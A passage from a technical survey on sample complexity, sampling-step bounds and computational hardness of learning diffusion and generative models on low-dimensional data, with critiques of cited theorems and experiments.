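The resulting error in total variation is of order n^(−α/(2α+D)). In W₁ it is of order n^(−(α+1−δ)/(2α+D)) for any fixed δ > 0. The exponent gains the extra 1 because a score error at low noise moves a sample only a short distance during sampling, while one at high noise can send it to the wrong part of the data. Errors at low noise therefore add less to W₁, but they count fully in total variation.

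These rates are nearly optimal for densities that fill the whole space, but they are too slow to be useful for images. With D = 3,072 and α = 3, halving the W₁ error takes about 10²³¹ times as many examples. Oko and colleagues also analyze data on a flat subspace of dimension d, for which d replaces D in the exponent. With d = 26, the factor falls to about 256.

In the same year, Chen, Huang and colleagues studied flat subspaces under different assumptions. They require the score within the subspace to be Lipschitz, and allow unbounded data with thin tails. *Intrinsic Wasserstein Rates for Score-Based Generative Models on Smooth Manifolds* (Fu, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) lists the error Chen, Huang and colleagues obtained in total variation distance as D · n^(−(1−δ)/(d+5)). This distance can be small only for the distribution within the subspace, because the generated images have leftover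 noise and almost never lie exactly on the subspace.

A flat subspace is a poor model of photographs, because it also contains the double exposures that result from averaging them.

### Unknown curved manifolds

Valentin De Bortoli's *Convergence of Denoising Diffusion Models under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2022) already covered curved manifolds, but it assumed an accurate score estimate. Zhang and colleagues report that his bound depends exponentially on the manifold's diameter. He also obtained a W₁ rate of n^(−1/d), which does not improve when the density is smoother. According to Oko and colleagues, this result assumes that the network fits the score of the noisy training set almost perfectly, so its rate is that of the empirical distribution.

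In 2024, Tang and Yang showed that a diffusion model can reach the minimax rate, n^(−(α+1)/(2α+d)), on an unknown curved manifold. Their bound, mentioned earlier, includes a factor that grows with D. Azangulov and colleagues give this factor as D^(α+d/2), while Fu and colleagues give it as e^D, which is about 10¹³³⁴ for CIFAR-10.

Azangulov and colleagues removed this factor by looking more closely at the noise. Gaussian noise in D coordinates has a length of about σ√D, but to denoise an image, a model only has to work out which point of the manifold it came from. Two candidate points are hard to tell apart because of the part of the noise along the line between them. They prove that this part is only of order σ√d, apart from logarithmic factors, for all pairs of points at once. For ImageNet with d = 26, √D is 388 and √d is about 5.

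Their estimator differs from an ordinary diffusion model, though. It uses some of the training images as anchors and lays a flat subspace through each anchor and its nearby anchors. Each subspace has only about log n dimensions. Small networks work inside these subspaces, and fixed formulas blend the networks' outputs. Training adjusts the small networks but not the subspaces. If one large network learns everything from pixel values instead, the guaranteed bound on the squared score error is larger by a factor of D.

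For d = 1 or 2, their estimator is just the exact score of the noisy training set, with no network. Running the diffusion backwards to zero noise with this score reproduces the training examples, so in these dimensions a model that copies its training data already reaches the optimal rate.

### The effect of curvature

Zhang and colleagues make the role of the reach τ explicit in their theorem, which requires the number of examples n to exceed τ^(−(2α+d)). This is equivalent to requiring the optimal smoothing width, n^(−1/(2α+d)), to be smaller than the reach. The model can then average over neighbouring examples without mixing different bends of the manifold. With α = 3 and d = 26, a reach of 0.7 requires about 91,000 examples, more than CIFAR-10 has, and a reach of 0.5 requires 4.3 billion.

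Under this condition, the W₁ error is at most of order

D^(γ+d/2+1) · n^(−(α+1)/(2α+d)).

For a reach of 1 or more, γ is at most α, rounded up. With α = 3 and d = 26, this gives a factor of up to D¹⁷, or about 10⁸⁸ for ImageNet. A smaller reach raises the power. At τ = 0.7 with ImageNet's 1.28 million images, γ is 16 and the factor is about 10¹⁵⁵. Zhang and colleagues present their bound's dependence on D as an improvement on Tang and Yang's. It is an improvement if Tang and Yang's factor is exponential in D, but not if that factor is D^(α+d/2), as Azangulov and colleagues describe it, because D^(α+d/2) is smaller than Zhang and colleagues' factor.

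Fu and colleagues raise another objection. The network that Zhang and colleagues construct has to compute the nearest point π(x), and the proof treats π as a general smooth function of D variables. Approximating such a function can introduce further hidden dependence on D. Fu and colleagues instead build a network that searches for the nearest point in d local coordinates, starting from fixed anchors and improving the estimate step by step. Their bound has the same exponent of n, and its exponent of D grows in proportion to d.

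The table leaves out logarithmic factors, and δ stands for any fixed positive number.

| Result | Assumption about the data | Distance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oko and colleagues | Smooth density in all D dimensions | W₁ | n^(−(α+1−δ)/(2α+D)) |
| Oko and colleagues | Smooth density on a flat subspace | W₁ | n^(−(α+1−δ)/(2α+d)) |
| Chen, Huang and colleagues | Flat subspace, Lipschitz score within it | Total variation | D · n^(−(1−δ)/(d+5)) |
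| De Bortoli | Manifold, near-perfect fit to the training set's score | W₁ | n^(−1/d) |
| Tang and Yang | Unknown manifold, smooth density | W₁ | D^(α+d/2) or e^D, times n^(−(α+1)/(2α+d)) |
| Azangulov and colleagues | The same, with d ≥ 3 | W₁ | n^(−(α+1)/(2α+d)) |
| Zhang and colleagues | The same, with the reach explicit | W₁ | D^(γ+d/2+1) · n^(−(α+1)/(2α+d)) |
| Fu and colleagues | The same, with d ≥ 3 | W₁ | D^(O(d)) · n^(−(α+1)/(2α+d)) |
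| Chakraborty and colleagues | Finite moments only | W_p | n^(−1/d) |

### Data with only finite moments

Chakraborty and colleagues bound the W_p error for any p ≥ 1 without assuming that the data lie on a manifold or have a smooth density. They assume only that the average of ‖X‖^q is finite for some q greater than both 2 and p, which images satisfy automatically because pixel values are bounded. The error is about n^(−1/d), where d is a version of the Wasserstein dimension that also works for unbounded data. Because the theorem does not require a manifold, image data can have crossings, pieces of different dimensions and sharp points such as the tip of the teapot cone.

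The tradeoff is that Chakraborty and colleagues' rate, n^(−1/d), is slower than Tang and Yang's n^(−(α+1)/(2α+d)) whenever d > 2 and α > 0. Chakraborty and colleagues nevertheless describe their result as sharper, even in the special case of a manifold and W₁.

The exponent of the error does not depend on D, but the exponent for the size of the network does. The network has to approximate a function of all D coordinates down to the scale of the leftover noise, which is about n^(−1/d). A grid with that spacing in D dimensions has roughly n^(D/d) cells, or about 10⁵⁵⁵ for CIFAR-10 with d = 26. The exponent in the theorem also depends on p and on the moments, but it too grows in proportion to D/d.

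The same problem affects the number of noise draws. A diffusion model trains on each image many times, with fresh random noise each time. The theorem's first guarantee assumes the exact average over all possible noise. The second uses a finite number of draws, and this number must again grow as a power of n with D/d in the exponent. Chakraborty and colleagues trained each diffusion model in their own experiment on at most 500,000 noisy images. The result limits the number of different photographs needed, but not the size of the network or the length of training.

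The training target deserves attention too. Zhang, Fu and Azangulov and their colleagues all measure a network's success by its distance from the true score, the one that belongs to the unknown distribution. Chakraborty and colleagues instead measure it by the distance from the score of the noisy training set. Their proof then starts from a bound of the form

W_p(true, generated) ≤ W_p(true, training set) + error in reproducing the training set.

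The second part includes the network's approximation error and the errors from using a finite number of sampling steps, starting from pure noise and leaving some noise at the end. Each of these errors shrinks as the model gets closer to returning its training images. A model that returned them perfectly, apart from the leftover noise, would satisfy the theorem, and its n^(−1/d) rate would be the rate obtained by copying the training images.

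The hidden constants are also large. In the proof, leftover noise alone contributes about √D · n^(−1/d) to the bound. For CIFAR-10 with d = 26, this term is about 37, while two CIFAR-10 images with pixel values between 0 and 1 are at most 55 apart. Chakraborty and colleagues also note that their theorem does not cover U-Nets or transformers, the networks practitioners use.

### How many sampling steps

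A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise in K steps, running its network once per step. Bounds on K usually assume an accurate score, so they concern the computation needed to generate an image, not the number of training examples.

Benton and colleagues proved in 2024 that the number of steps K needs to grow only linearly with D, up to logarithmic factors, for any distribution with a finite second moment. For low-dimensional data, Potaptchik and colleagues describe three improvements made within a year. Li and Yan found a sampler whose number of steps grows as d⁴ regardless of D, Azangulov and colleagues lowered this to d³, and Potaptchik and colleagues lowered it to d. Two weeks later, Huang, Wei and Chen independently published a similar bound with weaker assumptions about the data.

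The improvement depends on what the sampler holds fixed during a step. Let m(x) be the average of all clean images that could have produced the noisy image x, weighted by their probability. For noise that is simply added to the data, the score is

s(x) = (m(x) − x)/σ².

A simple sampler evaluates the score once per step and holds it constant. But x moves and σ shrinks during the step, so the term −x/σ² changes in all D coordinates, and the resulting error grows with D. The sampler can avoid this error by holding only m(x) fixed and recomputing the rest exactly, since x and σ are available at every moment. Li and Yan showed that only one choice of step coefficients makes the number of steps independent of D. Potaptchik and colleagues derive that choice from this idea and point out that it is the update rule of the original DDPM (Ho and colleagues, 2020).

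The remaining error comes from changes in m(x), which involve only d directions. In the flat Gaussian example, the expected squared distance between the clean image and m(x) is σ² times the soft count of dimensions, or about dσ². Potaptchik and colleagues use a bound of this form for curved manifolds, with extra logarithmic factors. They also use the fact that the successive values of m(x) form a martingale, meaning that the next value equals the present one on average. For a martingale, the expected squared changes add up to the expected square of the total change, so their sum cannot exceed the uncertainty at the start, however many steps there are.

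The schedule takes equal steps at high noise and then ever smaller ones, each a fixed fraction of the time that remains. If sampling stops at time t₀, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the generated images and real images with the same leftover noise is at most of the order of

ε² + (score error)² + d · log(1/t₀) · (log(1/t₀) + c) · (log(1/t₀) + log(1/ε) + log D) / K,

where c describes the complexity of the manifold and ε is a tolerance that the user chooses. The comparison has to be with noisy images, because the divergence from the clean distribution on the manifold would be infinite.

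No analysis of such samplers can do better than linear growth in d. Suppose the data consist of d independent copies of a one-dimensional variable, and all other coordinates are zero. With a perfect score, each copy contributes the same error, and Kullback–Leibler divergences of independent variables add up, so the total error at a fixed number of steps is proportional to d.

The constant c is needed because of tightly wound curves like the zigzag described earlier. Sampling from a curve that passes close to every point of a D-dimensional cube is about as hard as sampling from the whole cube. Potaptchik and colleagues exclude such curves by limiting the manifold's volume and requiring it to look flat on some minimum scale.

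They suggest that the result helps explain why diffusion models produce sharp images in fewer than 1,000 steps, since d for ImageNet is around 50 and D is about 150,000. The scaling supports this, but the bound itself does not show that 1,000 steps are enough. With t₀ = 0.0001, ε = 0.1 and c = 1, the three logarithmic factors multiply to about 2,200. For d = 50 and K = 1,000, the last term is then 110, but the bound would have to be well below 1 to be useful. The actual error is probably much smaller.

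Step counts for W₁ guarantees with a learned score can be much higher. Azangulov and colleagues' corollary for the optimal W₁ rate uses about n^((2α+d)/(α+1)) steps, which is 4 × 10³⁷ for CIFAR-10 with α = 3 and d = 26.

### Flow matching

Flow matching replaces random denoising with deterministic motion. A common version mixes a real image X with noise Z along a straight line, tX + (1 − t)Z, and trains a network to predict the average velocity v at each point and time. Sampling starts from noise at t = 0 and follows the velocity to t = 1. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (Mirafzali and Marinescu, 2026) explains that, under mild conditions, every diffusion has a deterministic flow with the same distribution at each time, and one can add noise to any flow without changing its distribution at each time, as long as one corrects the motion with the score.

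For the straight-line version, a short calculation gives

v(x) = (x + (1 − t) · s(x))/t.

Substituting the small-noise form of the score gives a velocity near t = 1 of (z − x)/(1 − t), plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1 − t. Here z is the clean image whose scaled-down copy tz lies nearest to x. The first term moves the noisy image in a straight line to z in exactly the time that remains. It is easier to represent than the score because it grows as one over the noise level, while the score grows as one over the noise level squared. The density appears only in the shrinking term, so the last part of the path gives a flow almost no information about the density. Huang, Han and colleagues cite an analysis with the same result: the final motion contracts towards the manifold and is neutral along it.

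The accuracy theorems for diffusion models do not carry over directly to deterministic flows. As Mirafzali and Marinescu explain, convergence bounds for diffusion compare the probabilities of whole random paths under the ideal and the learned process. Two slightly different deterministic flows can have no path in common, which makes the result of this comparison infinite. One remedy is to convert the learned velocity v into a score, s = (tv − x)/(1 − t), and sample with noise. The bounds then apply, but the conversion multiplies errors in the velocity by t/(1 − t), which is 99 at t = 0.99.

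## Whether training can find the structure in reasonable time

Most accuracy theorems for diffusion models assume that training has found the best network in some class. A computer could in principle find it by trying every network, but even a network with 1,000 weights, each limited to ten values, has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ versions. Gradient descent avoids this search by improving a single network step by step, but it may miss the best one. Having enough data therefore does not guarantee a feasible algorithm. Computer scientists usually call an algorithm feasible, or efficient, if its running time is polynomial, which means it grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

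### Evidence that a learning problem is hard

Researchers usually show that a problem is hard by proving it NP-hard. Song (2024), in *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation*, notes that nobody has done this for the typical case of a statistical learning problem, so researchers rely on other evidence.

One approach is to limit what the algorithm can do. A statistical-query algorithm never sees individual examples. It chooses a function with values between −1 and 1 and receives the function's average over the data distribution, with an error of up to τ. Gradient descent on large batches roughly fits this model, because a gradient is an average over examples, and an average over n examples has an error of about 1/√n. A lower bound in this model is a minimum number of queries that the algorithm must make.

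Parity is the standard example of a problem that is hard for statistical-query algorithms. Each input is a string of 100 random bits, and its label tells whether the number of ones in a secret set of positions is odd. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets, and any two of them give the same label for exactly half of the strings. A query therefore has nearly the same answer for almost every set, so it rules out very few of them. However, slightly more than 100 labelled strings usually determine the secret set, and an algorithm that treats them as linear equations finds it quickly. Statistical-query hardness is thus evidence that gradient training will be slow, but it doesn't rule out other efficient algorithms.

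Cryptographic hardness results rule out every efficient learning algorithm, but only if a problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible really is infeasible. The proof shows that an efficient learner could be used to solve that problem.

### A one-dimensional curve that is hard to learn

Kiani, Wang and Weber (2024), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*, show that this difficulty can remain even when data are low-dimensional. In the supervised learning problem they study, the inputs lie on a known manifold, and the task is to predict labels produced by an unknown network with one hidden layer. Learning can be hard even if d = 1 and the manifold bends only gently.

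Their manifold is a closed curve inside a D-dimensional cube of width 1. It follows a Gray code, a list of all strings of D bits in which each string differs from the next in one bit. For three bits, one such list is 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100. Each string is a corner of the cube, and the curve rounds the corners in this order along quarter circles of radius ½. Its reach is also ½, but because it passes all 2^D corners, it is about 10³⁰ long at D = 100.

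At every point of this curve, all but two coordinates are 0 or 1, so a random point on it is almost a random string of bits. Parity is therefore hard to learn on this curve too. A small network can compute the labels, but any statistical-query algorithm needs a number of queries exponential in some power of D. Kiani and colleagues also prove a cryptographic version that applies to all efficient algorithms if certain pseudorandom functions are secure.

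Increasing the reach makes learning easier only slowly. Kiani and colleagues obtain a reach of R by repeating each bit about 4R² times, which widens the curve's turns and leaves about D/(4R²) independent bits. With D = 150,528 and a reach of 5, 1,505 independent bits remain, and the curve passes about 10⁴⁵³ corners. If the reach grows faster than √D, the volume of the manifold can grow only polynomially with D, and learning becomes feasible. Kiani and colleagues leave open the case where the reach grows exactly as √D.

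When the manifold's volume is small enough, the learner can copy the label of the nearest example. This works if the examples cover the manifold so densely that nearly every new input has an example within ε of it, because the unknown network's output cannot change much over such a short distance. The number of examples needed is roughly the volume divided by ε^d, which is polynomial only because the theorem treats d as fixed. For d = 26, ε = 0.1 and a volume of 1, that is 10²⁶ examples, so the theorem does not guarantee feasible learning for photographs.

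Kiani and colleagues also trained networks in both settings. With inputs on a ten-dimensional sphere, 1,000 training examples gave a low test error at every ambient dimension D they tried. On the one-dimensional curve, training succeeded only when D was small, even though every step used fresh examples. They suspect real images fall between these cases, partly because dimension varies so much within a dataset. Their normal-bundle estimates for single classes of Fashion-MNIST ranged from 125 to 596.

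Generating points on the curve is still easy, because the curve is known and a program can pick a random place in the Gray code and return the matching point. Only the labels are secret. But the label can be added to the data as an extra coordinate. At a noise level that blurs this coordinate but leaves the bits readable, an accurate score would point towards the correct label and so solve the hard problem. This informal argument suggests that a low d and a large reach do not guarantee efficient score learning either, but Kiani and colleagues prove nothing about scores.

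### Hard distributions from simple generators

Learning a generative model from unlabeled data can be computationally hard. In *Learning (Very) Simple Generative Models Is Hard*, Chen, Li and Li (2022) consider distributions produced by passing m Gaussian random numbers through a network with one hidden layer, where each output depends on only about log m / log log m hidden units. They prove that no polynomial-time statistical-query algorithm can learn all such distributions, even if it only has to return a distribution close to the true one and need not recover the network. Efficient algorithms exist for networks without a hidden layer.

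The proof uses data that follow a non-Gaussian distribution along one secret direction and are exactly Gaussian in all perpendicular directions. The non-Gaussian distribution matches the mean, variance and higher moments of a Gaussian up to some high order, so averages of low-degree polynomials reveal almost nothing. A query can detect the difference only if it happens to align with the secret direction. A high-dimensional space has exponentially many directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another, so finding the secret one by guessing would take exponentially many queries.

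In this theorem, the number of outputs D can be any fixed power of m, while the data's intrinsic dimension d is at most m. A small ratio of d to D is therefore not enough to make learning feasible. (Adding coordinates that are always zero also lowers this ratio without making the problem easier.) But the lower bound grows with m, so it does not rule out efficient learning when m is small and fixed.

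A GAN may also fail without its discriminator detecting it. *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) builds such a case from a local pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient test can distinguish from random bits, although each output bit depends on only a few input bits. A pseudorandom generator that turns 100 bits into 200 can produce at most one in 2¹⁰⁰ of the possible 200-bit strings.

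If local pseudorandom generators exist, a GAN's generator can remain a fixed Wasserstein distance from its target while every discriminator of polynomial size, depth and steepness gives almost the same average output on the generated and target distributions. More data would not help, because this theorem concerns the loss on the full distributions. The theorem does not show that GAN training would produce a generator that fails in this way. In an experiment with a well-known candidate for a local pseudorandom generator, a discriminator trained by standard methods could not distinguish the candidate's outputs from uniform ones.

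### Hard-to-learn scores

With an accurate score, a diffusion model can sample efficiently from almost any distribution, so any computational difficulty must lie in learning the score. Song's hard examples are called Gaussian pancakes. The data lie in thin, evenly spaced layers along one secret direction and are Gaussian in all other directions. A plain Gaussian's score points towards the centre, while the pancakes' score also points towards the nearest layer. An accurate score estimate would therefore reveal whether the data have layers, and lattice-based cryptography relies on the assumption that no efficient algorithm can detect this.

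The obstacle is computation time. Ordinary residual networks can represent the score efficiently, and polynomially many examples are enough to find the secret direction by testing every candidate. But in 100 dimensions, covering all directions to within 0.1 takes on the order of 10¹⁰⁰ candidates.

*DDPM Score Matching and Distribution Learning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for mixtures of Gaussians with a different argument. It shows that accurate scores yield an estimate of the density, which would make it possible to solve a cryptographic problem.

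Whether pancakes are hard to generate depends on how one measures error. If the layers are a small distance s apart, a point drawn from a plain Gaussian is on average only about s/4 from the nearest layer, so plain Gaussian noise is already close to the pancakes in W₁. Song points out that no polynomial-time test could tell the two apart without the secret direction. A model could thus produce satisfactory samples without an accurate score. Not all generation is easy in W₁, though, because Chen, Li and Li prove a version of their lower bound for the Wasserstein distance.

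### Flat subspaces and independent parts

Proofs that gradient descent succeeds cover only a few simple cases. Song cites a proof by Shah and colleagues that gradient descent can learn the score of a mixture of two spherical Gaussians efficiently, in both the number of examples and computing time. Proofs for low-dimensional data usually simplify the training procedure.

In *Shallow diffusion networks provably learn hidden low-dimensional structure*, Boffi, Jacot and colleagues (2024) study networks with one very wide hidden layer and data on an unknown flat subspace. Their result requires only a limit on the overall size of the weights, whereas earlier theorems required an architecture built for the subspace or a limit on the number of nonzero weights. Each hidden unit responds to the input along a single direction, so a network that works inside the subspace needs no larger weights when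 D grows. The squared score error falls as n^(−2/(d+5)), apart from factors that depend on D and the noise level. With d = 26, halving this error takes about 46,000 times as many examples.

A high d is not always an obstacle. Boffi and colleagues also consider data that do not lie on any low-dimensional set. If the data consist of independent groups of variables, the size of the largest group determines how fast the error falls as examples are added, even if the groups together fill all D dimensions. For 1,000 independent groups of three variables each, halving the error takes only 16 times as many examples.

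However, both theorems are about the network with the lowest training loss, and finding that network is NP-hard in the worst case. Gradient descent with a penalty on large weights finds it if the hidden layer is wide enough, but Boffi and colleagues note that there is no useful known upper bound on how wide the layer must be in the worst case.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality*, simplify the problem until its exact solution is easy to compute. Their data follow a Gaussian on a d-dimensional subspace, with equal variance in every direction within it. Their denoiser projects a noisy image onto a learned subspace and rescales it. Minimising the diffusion loss then amounts to choosing the matrix U, with d perpendicular columns of length 1, that maximises

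Σ ‖Uᵀx_i‖²,

where x_i is the i-th training example. This is principal component analysis, which standard linear algebra solves quickly. Without noise in the data, d examples determine the subspace, so 26 are enough for d = 26. So few suffice because the model already assumes the distribution within the subspace.

With K subspaces, training becomes subspace clustering, which means sorting the examples into groups and finding a subspace for each. Wang and colleagues prove that the best solution recovers the true subspaces if they are perpendicular to one another and equally common and the noise is very small. The number of examples per subspace must be of order K⁶(d log K + log n). With K = 10 and d = 26, that is about 80 million, ignoring constants. The theorem doesn't guarantee that gradient descent finds this solution, but in simulations with D = 48 and d between 2 and 8, it usually did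 once there were enough examples.

The assumptions fit simple pictures better than photographs. Wang and colleagues fitted a mixture of Gaussians on subspaces to real datasets and compared its images with those a U-Net generated from the same noise. On Fashion-MNIST, the mixture's images were an average distance of 57.6 from the U-Net's, compared with 72.6 for those from a single full-dimensional Gaussian. On CIFAR-10, the distances were 31.3 and 33.6, and the mixture's images lacked fine detail.

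### Random features on flat and curved data

In a random-feature network, the hidden layer's weights are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output layer. The loss then has no local minima worse than the global minimum, and linear algebra gives the best output weights directly. In *Asymptotic Learning Curves for Diffusion Models with Random Features Score*, George and Macris (2026) calculate this network's exact average error as n, d, D and the number of hidden units all go to infinity in fixed proportions.

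One model generates data by multiplying d Gaussian random numbers by a random matrix and then applying a function g to each of the D coordinates. If g leaves the coordinates unchanged, the data lie on a flat subspace, and the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to d. If g is nonlinear, the data lie on a curved manifold and the advantage of a low d shrinks.

This is because the network responds to the curved data almost as if they were flat data with independent noise in every coordinate. If g is the hyperbolic tangent, rescaled to give each coordinate a variance of 1, its best linear approximation explains about 93% of the variance. The other 7% comes from curvature, but it affects the network like noise in all D dimensions. George and Macris prove a restricted version of this equivalence and assume it more generally. Their result also depends on the hidden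 layer staying random, so it doesn't rule out a larger benefit for a network that learns its features.

### Collapse and refine

The collapse-and-refine method of Huang, Han and colleagues trains two networks in turn. The first learns its own features and is trained at very low noise, where it learns the score's strong pull towards the manifold. It is then held fixed while the second, which uses random features, learns the weaker density and curvature terms.

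For the first stage, Huang, Han and colleagues prove that training reaches the best denoiser, even on a curved manifold. But the proof assumes infinitely many hidden units and unlimited data. It also adds random noise to the weights and lowers it extremely slowly, according to

λ(s) = (1 + log(1 + s)/Γ)^(−1/3),

where s is the training time and Γ has to exceed some unknown constant. Halving the noise takes until about s = e^(7Γ), which is 2.5 × 10³⁰ for Γ = 10. The theorem guarantees that training eventually succeeds, but sets no limit on how long it takes.

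Linear algebra solves the second stage quickly. If v is the variance of the noise added to the data, the squared score error is at most of order

v + 1/(n · v^(2+d/(d+2))),

apart from logarithmic factors. If v shrinks at the best rate as n grows, halving this bound takes fewer than 16 times as many examples, whatever the value of d. This surprisingly mild dependence on d comes from a further assumption, that random features with bounded weights can represent the density and curvature terms. As Huang, Han and colleagues acknowledge, the manifold hypothesis doesn't imply this.

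They also bound the error of the generated distribution, measured by W₂, at about n^(−1/(d+6)). With d = 26, halving this bound takes about 4.3 billion times as many examples. The theorem requires a known flat subspace that contains the manifold and has a dimension that depends only on d. At high noise, it uses the exact score of the noisy training set instead of the network.

The practical version, SiLD, trains an autoencoder to reconstruct clean data from slightly noisy data and then trains a diffusion model on the codes. Huang, Han and colleagues tested it on Stacked MNIST, whose images combine three random digits in the red, green and blue channels. SiLD had a Fréchet inception distance of 7.95, compared with 16.15 for a latent diffusion model that used a VAE as its autoencoder. Replacing the VAE with an ordinary autoencoder, trained without noise, gave 8.20, which is not significantly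 different from SiLD's score. SiLD's improvement over the VAE version therefore seems to come from dropping the VAE's penalty on the codes rather than from learning the pull towards the manifold.

Results on molecules support the same conclusion. The table gives Fréchet ChemNet distances, which compare generated and real molecules using features from a chemistry neural network. Lower distances are better.

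| Dataset | Latent diffusion with VAE | SiLD | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| QM9 | 4.28 | 4.41 | 4.98 |
| HIV | 60.91 | 10.43 | 2.91 |
| MUV | 41.20 | 19.48 | 4.06 |
| PCBA | 77.10 | 17.79 | 7.38 |

SiLD's large gains on HIV and PCBA are partly due to a failure of the comparison model. When Huang, Han and colleagues passed real HIV molecules through that model's VAE, fewer than 1% of the outputs were distinct, so the diffusion model had almost nothing to learn from. The ordinary autoencoder again did about as well as SiLD on all four datasets, and the transformer, which generates molecules one symbol at a time, did best on three of them.

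### What makes the easy cases easy

Low dimension makes learning feasible only with other assumptions. If d is fixed, limiting the manifold's volume is enough for supervised learning, but limiting its curvature is not. If d grows with the size of the problem, even a limited volume helps little, because covering the manifold takes exponentially many examples. The proofs then require the distribution itself to have a simple form, such as being Gaussian on a subspace or having a score that random features can represent.

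Simple averages of the data also reveal more in the easy cases than in the hard ones. For a Gaussian on a subspace, the covariance matrix identifies the subspace, so an algorithm can improve its guess gradually. Parities and hidden non-Gaussian directions barely affect such averages, and a nearly correct guess may look no better than a random one. Photographs resemble the easy cases at least in part, since neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated and principal component analysis detects their coarse structure. No theorem shows that their finer structure is as easy to find. Song calls it an open problem to find assumptions that exclude the hard distributions and still describe realistic data.

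It is also unclear whether image manifolds have a small enough volume. Kiani and colleagues cite some empirical evidence that they may not.

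## Experiments that vary the dimension of the data

According to the theorems, learning gets much harder as the intrinsic dimension d rises, but not as the ambient dimension D does. Researchers can't test this directly on photographs, because they can't set the intrinsic dimension of a photo dataset. Instead, they have trained networks on artificial images, limiting d by fixing most of a generator's inputs or by moving a shape in only a few ways.

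### Classifiers trained on GAN images

Pope and colleagues used the image generator BigGAN to make pictures of two dog breeds, basenjis and beagles, letting 16, 32, 64 or 128 of its inputs vary. They reduced every picture to 32 by 32 pixels and trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, to tell the breeds apart. They trained it until it fitted its whole training set, then measured its error on 1,700 other pictures. The classifier needed more training pictures to reach the same test error when more inputs varied.

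A second experiment left all 128 inputs free and increased the width of the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels, which raised D from 768 to 196,608. This had little or no effect on the number of training pictures needed.

BigGAN's images are 128 pixels wide, and Pope and colleagues enlarged them by copying pixels, so the 256-pixel version contains each pixel four times. This is a fair test of the ambient dimension D, because the theory also compares the same manifold in spaces of different dimensions. But it doesn't show that large photographs are as easy to learn from as small ones, because the extra pixels in a real photograph add detail, which may raise the intrinsic dimension d.

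The experiment on d is harder to interpret, partly because the number of free inputs is only an upper limit on d. The estimates for basenjis did not rise beyond 64 inputs. Freeing inputs also makes the pictures more varied. If each free input has variance 1, a typical list of inputs is at a distance of about 4 from the all-zero list with 16 free inputs, and about 11 with 128. With few free inputs, the basenjis all look much alike, and so do the beagles, so the breeds may be easier to tell apart regardless of d. Shrinking the inputs to keep the typical distance constant would separate the two effects, but Pope and colleagues report no such test.

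They also trained classifiers on the noisy CIFAR-10 photographs and the printed characters they had used to test the estimator. For the photographs, the number of examples needed rose largely in line with the number of noise dimensions. But adding dimensions also made the noise stronger. If the noise is uniform on a cube of width 1, its typical distance from its mean is 4.6 with 256 dimensions and 14.6 with 2,560. Stronger noise hides more of the picture, which would make classification harder even if the dimension stayed the same.

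For the printed characters, classifiers generally needed more examples with each added kind of transformation. This experiment comes closest to the teapot example, since each transformation adds one recognisable way for the images to vary, but it too makes the images more varied overall.

For real images, Pope and colleagues could only compare datasets. They drew five random pairs of classes from each of four collections, resized every image to 32 by 32 pixels and trained a classifier on each pair. At one neighbourhood size, the average estimates of d were 9.8 for MNIST, 11.6 for SVHN, 15.9 for CIFAR-10 and 19.8 for ImageNet. The number of training examples needed mostly increased in this order, but the curves crossed in several places when training sets were small, and SVHN and CIFAR-10 were closer than their estimates suggest. Pope and colleagues conclude that d matters but is not the only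 factor. Published accuracies support this. CIFAR-100 has a lower estimated d than CIFAR-10, yet the best accuracy at the time was 93.5% on CIFAR-100 and 99.4% on CIFAR-10, presumably because CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes.

All of these experiments test classification, so they don't test the rates for learning a distribution. A classifier only has to find the boundary between the classes. If the shape of the ears were enough to tell the two breeds apart, it could ignore all other variation in the pictures. A generative model has to reproduce all of the variation, with the right frequencies.

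### Generative models trained on GAN images

Chakraborty and Bartlett (2024), in *A Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Autoencoders for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data*, adapted the method to generation. They produced 11,000 pictures of soap bubbles with a bidirectional GAN, leaving 2 or 16 of its 128 inputs free, and reduced them to 28 by 28 pixels. They then trained Wasserstein autoencoders on 2,000 to 10,000 of these pictures. These models learn to compress and rebuild images, while a penalty keeps the distribution of the codes close to a simple one. They tried two versions of the penalty, one computed by a GAN-style discriminator. With both versions, the Fréchet inception distance (FID) of the generated pictures and the reconstruction error were lower for 2 free inputs than for 16.

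The length of the code could explain much of this difference. Chakraborty and Bartlett always used codes of eight numbers, which are more than enough for pictures that vary in 2 ways but too few for pictures that vary in 16. No smooth decoder can rebuild a 16-dimensional set exactly from eight numbers, so some of the error might remain no matter how many training pictures they used. Their theorem assumes that an exact decoder exists.

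The theorem also predicts how fast the error should fall as the number of pictures, n, grows. Its bound falls as n^(−1/(d+2)), so going from 2,000 to 10,000 pictures should reduce the bound by 33% for d = 2 and by 9% for d = 16. Chakraborty and Bartlett compare the heights of the error curves but report no fitted slopes, so they don't test this prediction.

Chakraborty and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a diffusion model in 2026, alongside their theorem on data with finite moments. They used BigGAN pictures of basenjis, soap bubbles and goldfish, with 10 or 100 free inputs, again at 28 by 28 pixels. They trained a U-Net on sets of 1,000 to 10,000 pictures, making 50 passes through each set, and then computed the FID between 256 generated pictures and 256 held-out BigGAN pictures. The FID, averaged over ten repetitions, was always substantially lower with 10 free inputs, and the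 gap widened slightly as the training set grew.

There are three problems with attributing this gap to sample complexity:

- **The length of training.** With 64 pictures per update, 50 epochs amount to 800 updates for 1,000 pictures and about 7,850 for 10,000. A model trained on more pictures is therefore also trained for longer. Both kinds of picture get the same number of updates at each size, but the more varied kind may need more of them.
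- **The small number of generated pictures.** FID fits a Gaussian to the features of each set of pictures and computes the squared W₂ distance between the two Gaussians. Even two sets of 256 real pictures would have an FID above zero, because their average features differ by chance. This chance difference grows in proportion to the variance of the features.
- **The variety of the pictures.** Pictures with 100 free inputs are probably more varied than pictures with 10, so their FID would be higher even if both models were perfect. Averaging over repetitions doesn't remove this bias. Comparing two sets of real pictures would show how large it is.

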